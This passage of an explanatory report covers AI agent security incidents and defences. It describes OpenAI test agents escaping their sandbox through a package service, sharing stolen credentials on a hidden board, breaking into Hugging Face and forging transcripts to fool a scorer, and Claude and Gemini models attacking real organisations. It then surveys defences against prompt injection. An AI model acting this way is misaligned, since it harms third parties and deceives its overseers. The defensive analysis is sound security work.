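
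The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange, which OpenAI described in an August talk, as the moment OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

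Most of the delay was in detection. Agents had regained internet access eleven and a half days before the alert on 19 July, and responders began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours after it. OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents with an attack on another company, counting from their first internet access through Artifactory on 26 May.

### Which parts failed?

| Part | What failed | Earlier warning |
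|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and egress | The containers had no direct internet access, but they could use a service that did | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May |
| Shared credentials | Many runs used one credential, and a flaw turned it into administrator access | Responders found unauthorised administrator accounts on 5 July |
| Unintended channel | Agents in separate runs could exchange methods, files and stolen credentials | An agent left the first note on 12 May |
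| Model behaviour | Agents with blocked or impossible tasks tried to get around their limits | An agent tried to use Artifactory to reach blocked files on 8 May |
| Human response | Staff noticed the activity but did not stop the tests or inform the right leaders | On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June |

The shared credential mattered less in July than in June. OpenAI had removed it from new runs, but the agents still reached the internet and rebuilt their message board. A stronger container would not have been enough to stop them either, because their main route to the internet was a service outside the container.

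The channel made the other failures much worse, because one agent's discovery of the Hugging Face credentials became useful to hundreds of others.

The agents also had trouble identifying one another, because anyone could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

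### Why did the agents keep going?

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Some of the behaviour had developed in training, so the difficult test does not fully explain it. OpenAI found cases in which agents had got around a limit and were rewarded for completing the task. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. Sharing data without permission also increased sharply.

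The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had found a way to calculate any task's flag. However, in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

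An AI model reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had little time to check these labels, and the two motives overlap, so the evidence for a single main motive is fairly weak. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

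The agents' instructions limited them to one intended weakness in one target program, and many agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But acknowledging the limit rarely changed what the agents did. One agent's stated reasons for continuing were that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

Agents also tried to falsify their transcripts to deceive the scoring program. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls with a false command or result. The known cases were small tests, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people. Still, transcripts are a main source of evidence about what an agent has done, so a forgery meant for a scoring program could also mislead an investigator.

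### When the internet was open by mistake

The Anthropic and Google cases began with mistakes in how people set up the tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares them with the OpenAI incident, using company statements and press reports.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from supposedly offline simulations that another company had set up. In one case, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and the model treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In another, a model published a malicious software package in the public library for the Python programming language. Automated scanners and other users could have run the package, so the damage might have spread well beyond the intended target.

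In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's review of past tests had missed it because the review left out some sessions. Any incident rate based on that review, such as the rough figure of one in 23,500 runs, therefore comes from incomplete data.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three organisations in May, during tests by the security company Irregular. Again, the environment was supposed to be closed but had internet access. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. A Google executive told reporters that Gemini had treated the websites as part of its test.

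| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to real systems | Agents exploited flaws in an internal service | The test environment had internet access by mistake | The test environment had internet access by mistake |
| Reported result | A break-in at Hugging Face and a compromise of OpenAI's own research systems | Access to real systems and a malicious public package | Access to protected systems at three organisations |
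| Public evidence | Detailed reports from both companies and an outside investigation | Anthropic's account and press reports | Statements to journalists |

These two kinds of failure need different tests. Trying to load a web page would have exposed the mistakes in the Anthropic and Google cases. At OpenAI, the page would have failed to load because the route to the internet ran through Artifactory, so the same test would have wrongly suggested that there was no route.

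The incidents with the Claude and Gemini models show that a model may attack a real organisation when its prompt describes a simulation but the network doesn't block access to real systems. Because of the misconfiguration, the models never had to break out, so we can't tell from these incidents whether they could have.

### When did models stop?

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised another's activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A second agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the possible harm, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had found. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (trying to trick a person into giving access), and the third agent dropped the idea.

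None of the agents alerted a person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of those said they didn't because there was no obvious way to report the problem, but they hadn't looked for one.

One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped after recognising that its target was real. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but only after it had entered the organisations' systems. Stopping at that point can limit the damage but can't prevent the unauthorised access.

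These examples can't show how often models stop when they notice a real target. If a model stops before it does anything, there is no break-in to report, so the run may never appear in a public account.

### How reliable are the accounts?

OpenAI investigated its own mistakes and decided what to publish, although it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate the main findings. Outside sources support parts of its account. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog's release notes list eight security flaws in Artifactory. But the evidence for the warnings in May and the events of 19 July comes mostly from OpenAI.

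Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions took into account how the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

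The investigators estimate that their records of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July are more than 90% complete. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its work and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the explanations of the agents' motives.

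The investigation did not cover OpenAI's security response or its plans to prevent another incident. Investigators also couldn't question the main research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away.

There is much less evidence about Gemini. When Raftari wrote in September, Google had published no technical report, and the public did not know the model's version, the organisations' names or what data Gemini had accessed. Without logs, nobody outside Google can check its statement that Gemini stopped each time. Google reportedly did not announce the incidents earlier because it had concluded they caused the organisations no damage.

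### Would the normal safeguards have prevented the attack?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off safeguards for their tests, so these incidents can't show how often the companies' ordinary products would behave this way. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

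OpenAI calls the experiments behind this result preliminary. Its report doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and the word "can" suggests the reduction may not always be so large. One passage attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness and another to the Codex harness. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim because safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI doesn't mention any outside group that repeated the experiment.

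A hundredfold reduction would be valuable, but it might not protect a large fleet. If 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, seven still would. The real number could be lower, since many agents joined only after others had made progress. But a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

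## Which defences still hold when one part fails?

The attack on Hugging Face followed failures in several parts at once. Owners therefore need defences that keep working when another part fails, although each of these defences still depends on something being trustworthy.

| What fails | What can still work | What that defence must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a hostile instruction | Checks on actions and data outside the model | The checking software, its machine and the owner's rules |
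| A credential leaks | Limits that the receiving service enforces | The service and whoever issued the credential |
| An attacker breaks out of the sandbox | Permission checks and credentials on another machine | That machine, and services that refuse requests from elsewhere |
| An attacker takes over a peer | Limits on what the peer's messages can change | A reliable record of which text came from the peer |

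Suppose a stranger emails Dana's café to ask whether it caters for parties. The email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to change the delivery address on Friday's order, send the stranger Dana's appointments and include the password for the supplier's online shop. The model core follows all three.

### When the model follows a hostile instruction

Training makes models harder to mislead, but a determined attacker can often still mislead them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences. Dana therefore needs controls that limit the damage after the model has been misled.

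#### Checking every tool call

A policy check is ordinary software between the model core and the tools. It compares each requested call with a set of rules and blocks any call that breaks them. *Progent* (2025) presents a system in which a rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. Dana could restrict the ordering tool to the café's address, so the attempt to redirect Friday's order would fail however convincing the email was.

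Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long. Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outsiders. The model can propose new rules during the task, but by then it may have read a hostile email. A separate program therefore compares the old and new rules using formal logic. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the program automatically accepts a new policy *P*′ only if

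A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

Anything broader needs approval, which applied to 6% of the changes in the tests.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on it from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every broader policy. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed. These figures come from the benchmarks' standard attacks, so they don't show how Progent would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

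Checks on tool calls can stop many more attacks than warnings to the model. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into such checks, compared several defences on AgentDojo. Marking outside text as untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request reduced it to 31.9%. With NOMOS, no attack succeeded in 288 tests, although a true rate of about 1% could still produce that result.

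However, such rules can't stop Dana's appointments from leaking, because the assistant must be able to reply to anyone who writes, and the address is the same whether or not the reply includes the appointments. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) observes that what a check can enforce depends on the information available at that point.

#### Labelling data by source

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. In *APPA* (2026), a label consists of *R*, the set of parties who may read the data, and *t*, the level of trust in its source. When two pieces of data contribute to the same text, their labels combine:

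(*R*₁, *t*₁) ∧ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

Only people who may read both pieces can read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as its less trusted source.

| Text | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email | Dana and the stranger | Low |
| Dana's appointments | Dana | High |
| The catering menu | Everyone | High |
| A reply based on the email and the appointments | Dana | Low |
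| A reply based on the email and the menu | Dana and the stranger | Low |

If the mail tool sends text only to people who are allowed to read it, the assistant can send the stranger the menu but not the appointments. The ordering tool can also accept delivery addresses only from highly trusted sources, which rules out any address from the email.

This is harder in practice because the model core mixes everything in its context. After the assistant has read the calendar, a cautious system has to treat all the assistant's later output as private, even a reply with the menu. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists among the open problems how to decide which parts of a context to label separately.

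CaMeL, a design from 2025, avoids some of this mixing by using two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model plans the task from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. The design works better for a request such as "send the menu to anyone who asks about catering" than for "deal with my mail", because the right plan for the second depends on what is in the mail.

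Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose the assistant sends the menu if Dana is free on Saturday and a refusal if she isn't. Neither message contains a calendar entry, but the stranger learns whether she is free. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, another labelling system, doesn't cover this kind of leak.

#### Delaying the decision

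Some actions look the same in ordinary work and in an attack. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor at the edge of a microVM. The monitor covers both scripts and tool calls and requires no changes to the agent. The owner specifies which sources to trust, which data are sensitive and who may receive them. The monitor decides clear cases immediately and holds other actions while the agent continues on a private copy of its files.

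For example, a web page might lead a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so KAIROS holds the change. If the script then tries to send out a private key, KAIROS blocks the transfer, and a second model or a person can reject the script because of the attempt.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Hempel and colleagues also tested KAIROS against an attacker who rewrote the hostile instructions to defeat it, and report that it still offered the best balance of security and task completion.

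The labels work only if the agent doesn't disguise the data, for instance by encoding Dana's appointments as a list of dishes. An agent that did this would still have to send its message through KAIROS, but KAIROS might not block it. The second model is also vulnerable because it reads the same hostile text as the agent, although it can decide only the cases the policy leaves open.

### When a credential leaks

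The email also asks for the password to the supplier's shop. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that agents consistently leaked credentials, sometimes while monitoring an inbox for a user who had never asked them to log in anywhere.

A credential broker is a program that uses passwords and keys on an agent's behalf without showing them to the agent. With the broker that Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe, an order would go through these steps:

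1. The assistant asks the broker for permission to place orders at the supplier's shop.
2. The broker checks its policy and returns a reference that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of uses.
3. The assistant sends back the reference with the details of the order.
4. The broker checks the destination, size and format of the request, adds the credential and sends it to the shop.
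5. The broker removes any credentials from the shop's response, passes the response to the assistant and records the transaction.

The assistant now has no password to put in its reply. It could still submit a harmful order in the correct format, so Dana also needs the rule about delivery addresses.

In Jin and colleagues' tests of web requests, the broker cut the rate of leaked keys from 100% to zero, and every harmless request succeeded. It typically added 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a command on another computer. These were small local tests with fixed prompts, and no attacker adapted to the broker. Even the unprotected systems never used a credential outside its permitted scope, so we can't tell from these tests whether CapSeal prevents such misuse.

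*Caging the Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a group of healthcare agents, after an audit found keys scattered through start-up scripts and settings files. A small program beside each agent now holds the keys. An attacker who takes over an agent can send requests that the program allows, but can't copy the keys.

If a credential leaks anyway, the thief can contact the service directly and bypass all of Dana's controls. Only the service can then limit the damage, by enforcing the credential's narrow permissions and short lifetime or by requiring a private key that the thief doesn't have.

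### When an attacker breaks out of the sandbox

KAIROS and CapSeal run on the computer that hosts the agent. KAIROS's threat model excludes escapes from the virtual machine, and CapSeal's excludes attackers with administrator rights on the host. If a malicious script escaped to Dana's laptop and gained those rights, it could read the broker's passwords and turn off the policy checks.

Dana could put these controls on another machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a gateway that authorises tool calls away from the agent's computer, so breaking out of the sandbox doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the rules. The script could still make any request the gateway allows, much as OpenAI's agents got out through a package service they had permission to use. The services must also refuse requests that don't come through the gateway, or the script could bypass the gateway with a password found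 on the laptop.

### When a peer is compromised

If Dana lets the supplier's agent propose delivery times but not edit the assistant's instructions, an attacker who controls the supplier's agent still can't edit those instructions. The attacker can still send a false delivery time, because Dana has chosen to trust that agent for delivery times.

An attacker may also combine several permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that tracks a session's history, permissions and budget to reject forbidden combinations. It might let an agent read Dana's calendar or write to a stranger, but not do one after the other. This works only if the owner has forbidden the right combinations and the system decides on requests one at a time.

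*Bounded Agents* also tests such limits by inserting the benchmark's malicious tool call directly into the agent's run, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The result then depends mainly on the check, whereas in an ordinary benchmark a weak check can look strong because the model ignored the attack.

### Why layers can fail together

Suppose a policy check and an information-flow check each miss 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time. But if one administrator account controls both checks and attackers gain access to it in 2% of cases, the combined failure rate is

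*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*₁*p*₂ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%

where *q* is the chance that the attacker gets the account, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the checks miss attacks. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared account. A third check under the same account would barely reduce it.

A shared credential has the same effect, because a thief who copies it can disable every layer that accepts it. If two layers depend on the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat both. If one person administers both layers, an attacker may need to deceive only that person, even if the layers have separate passwords. Layers are independent only if they share no credential, service or administrator.

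Some security products run in the same process as the agent they control. Zou and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which, according to its documentation, doesn't provide operating-system-level isolation. Malicious code in the same process could bypass its checks. The second model in KAIROS may also share the weaknesses of the agent's model.

Dana manages her virtual machine, broker and rules from one laptop, so moving the broker to another computer would help little if the same login opened both computers. It would be safer to have the supplier phone her before accepting a new delivery address, because even an attacker with complete control of the laptop couldn't answer that call.

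### A new operating system or added controls?

Two designs from 2026 would build these protections into the software beneath the agent. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent declare in advance which data, services and actions it needs. The system would then create an environment that provides only those. An agent that had declared no need for the internet would have no function for opening a connection. A gateway outside the environment would hold the credentials and communicate with other services.

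AgentKernel keeps the existing operating system and adds a compulsory layer between the agent and its model, tools and storage. Before a tool starts, this layer would decide which system calls the tool may make, based partly on where the data behind the request came from. The Linux kernel would then enforce the decision on the tool and every program it starts. An ordinary check of a tool's inputs can't do this, because a tool with harmless inputs may still start a harmful program.

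Either design would let the protections share information. Separate products often use incompatible labels, so a mail filter may mark a text as untrusted in a form that a memory store can't read. But integration also means that more of the security depends on a single component. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stole the signing key of AgentKernel's registry could forge any agent's identity. In AgenticOS, one layer handles the rules, permissions, labels and logs, and Zhao and colleagues recommend splitting it into isolated parts.

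Both designs are still proposals. Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a conceptual architecture and report no measurements. They expect its extra checks to slow agents down, and existing software couldn't run in it without changes. Zou and colleagues compare AgentKernel with six other systems using their own ratings, and leave formal proofs of its security to later work.

There is more evidence for added controls. The Progent team ran the benchmark tests and also connected its software to three existing agent systems: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands. The main danger is that separate controls leave gaps. Pirch and colleagues found that minor mistakes were enough to let an attacker change the settings of IronClaw, despite its focus on security.

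### What the AI industry recommends

In June 2026, an industry body of leading AI developers published an overview of current practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) covers each part of the agent:

| Part | Practices |
|---|---|
| Model | Train it to put its system prompt above instructions from outsiders |
| Surrounding system | Confine code, limit access to files and the network, and use classifiers to flag likely attacks |
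| Harness | Log and monitor actions, mark untrusted text and block links that could carry data out |
| Tools | Offer a directory of vetted tools, and test others in a sandbox before they can use real data |

The Forum also recommends asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. It advises that developers not rely on detecting attacks, and that they set limits that text in the model's context can't override. For riskier uses, it suggests that no single agent have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Dana could let one agent read mail from strangers and another read the calendar. The hostile email would then reach an agent that had no appointments to leak, but that agent also couldn't tell a customer whether Dana was free to cater a party.

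The Forum concedes that narrow access can make an agent less useful, and that permissions that expire after each task fit poorly with recurring work such as updating a calendar every day. It adds that requests for confirmation may create an illusion of oversight if people approve them without reading them. The Forum based its overview on discussions with security experts and reports no tests of its own, so the overview is better evidence of what developers consider sensible than of what works.

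### How much usefulness do the limits cost?

Agents are useful largely because they can read widely and act on what they find, so strict confinement can defeat their purpose. The table shows how often agents completed harmless AgentDojo tasks with and without several defences. The figures for Progent come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. The tests used different models and sets of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

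| Defence | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| NOMOS | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| KAIROS | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| KAIROS, refusing every unclear action | 82.7% | 42.7% |
| aiAuthZ, with a list of approved payees | 100% | 80% |

The objection is convincing for crude limits. Refusing every unclear action halved the number of tasks that agents completed with KAIROS and brought no measurable gain in security. In the aiAuthZ test, the two models had already resisted every attack, so the gateway's only effect was to block one legitimate payment to a new payee. This lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 20 percentage points, which suggests that the test had only five such tasks.

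More precise limits interfere much less with an agent's work, and they can help it finish tasks when someone attacks it. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Progent would increase the total number of completed tasks only if more than about 30% of tasks involved an attack, which is probably far more than Dana would ever see, so the case for using it depends on the harm it prevents. If 10 of her next 1,000 tasks contained an attack, at these rates Progent would leave about 30 more tasks unfinished and prevent about four successful attacks. Dana could do the unfinished tasks herself, but she couldn't undo the harm if an attack leaked her calendar.

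Zou and colleagues argue that reliable limits can also make agents more useful, because owners can safely give them more access. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible in cases like Dana's. She doesn't let her assistant pay invoices. If a gateway allowed only small payments to suppliers she had already approved, she could hand over most of that work and make the first payment to each new supplier herself.
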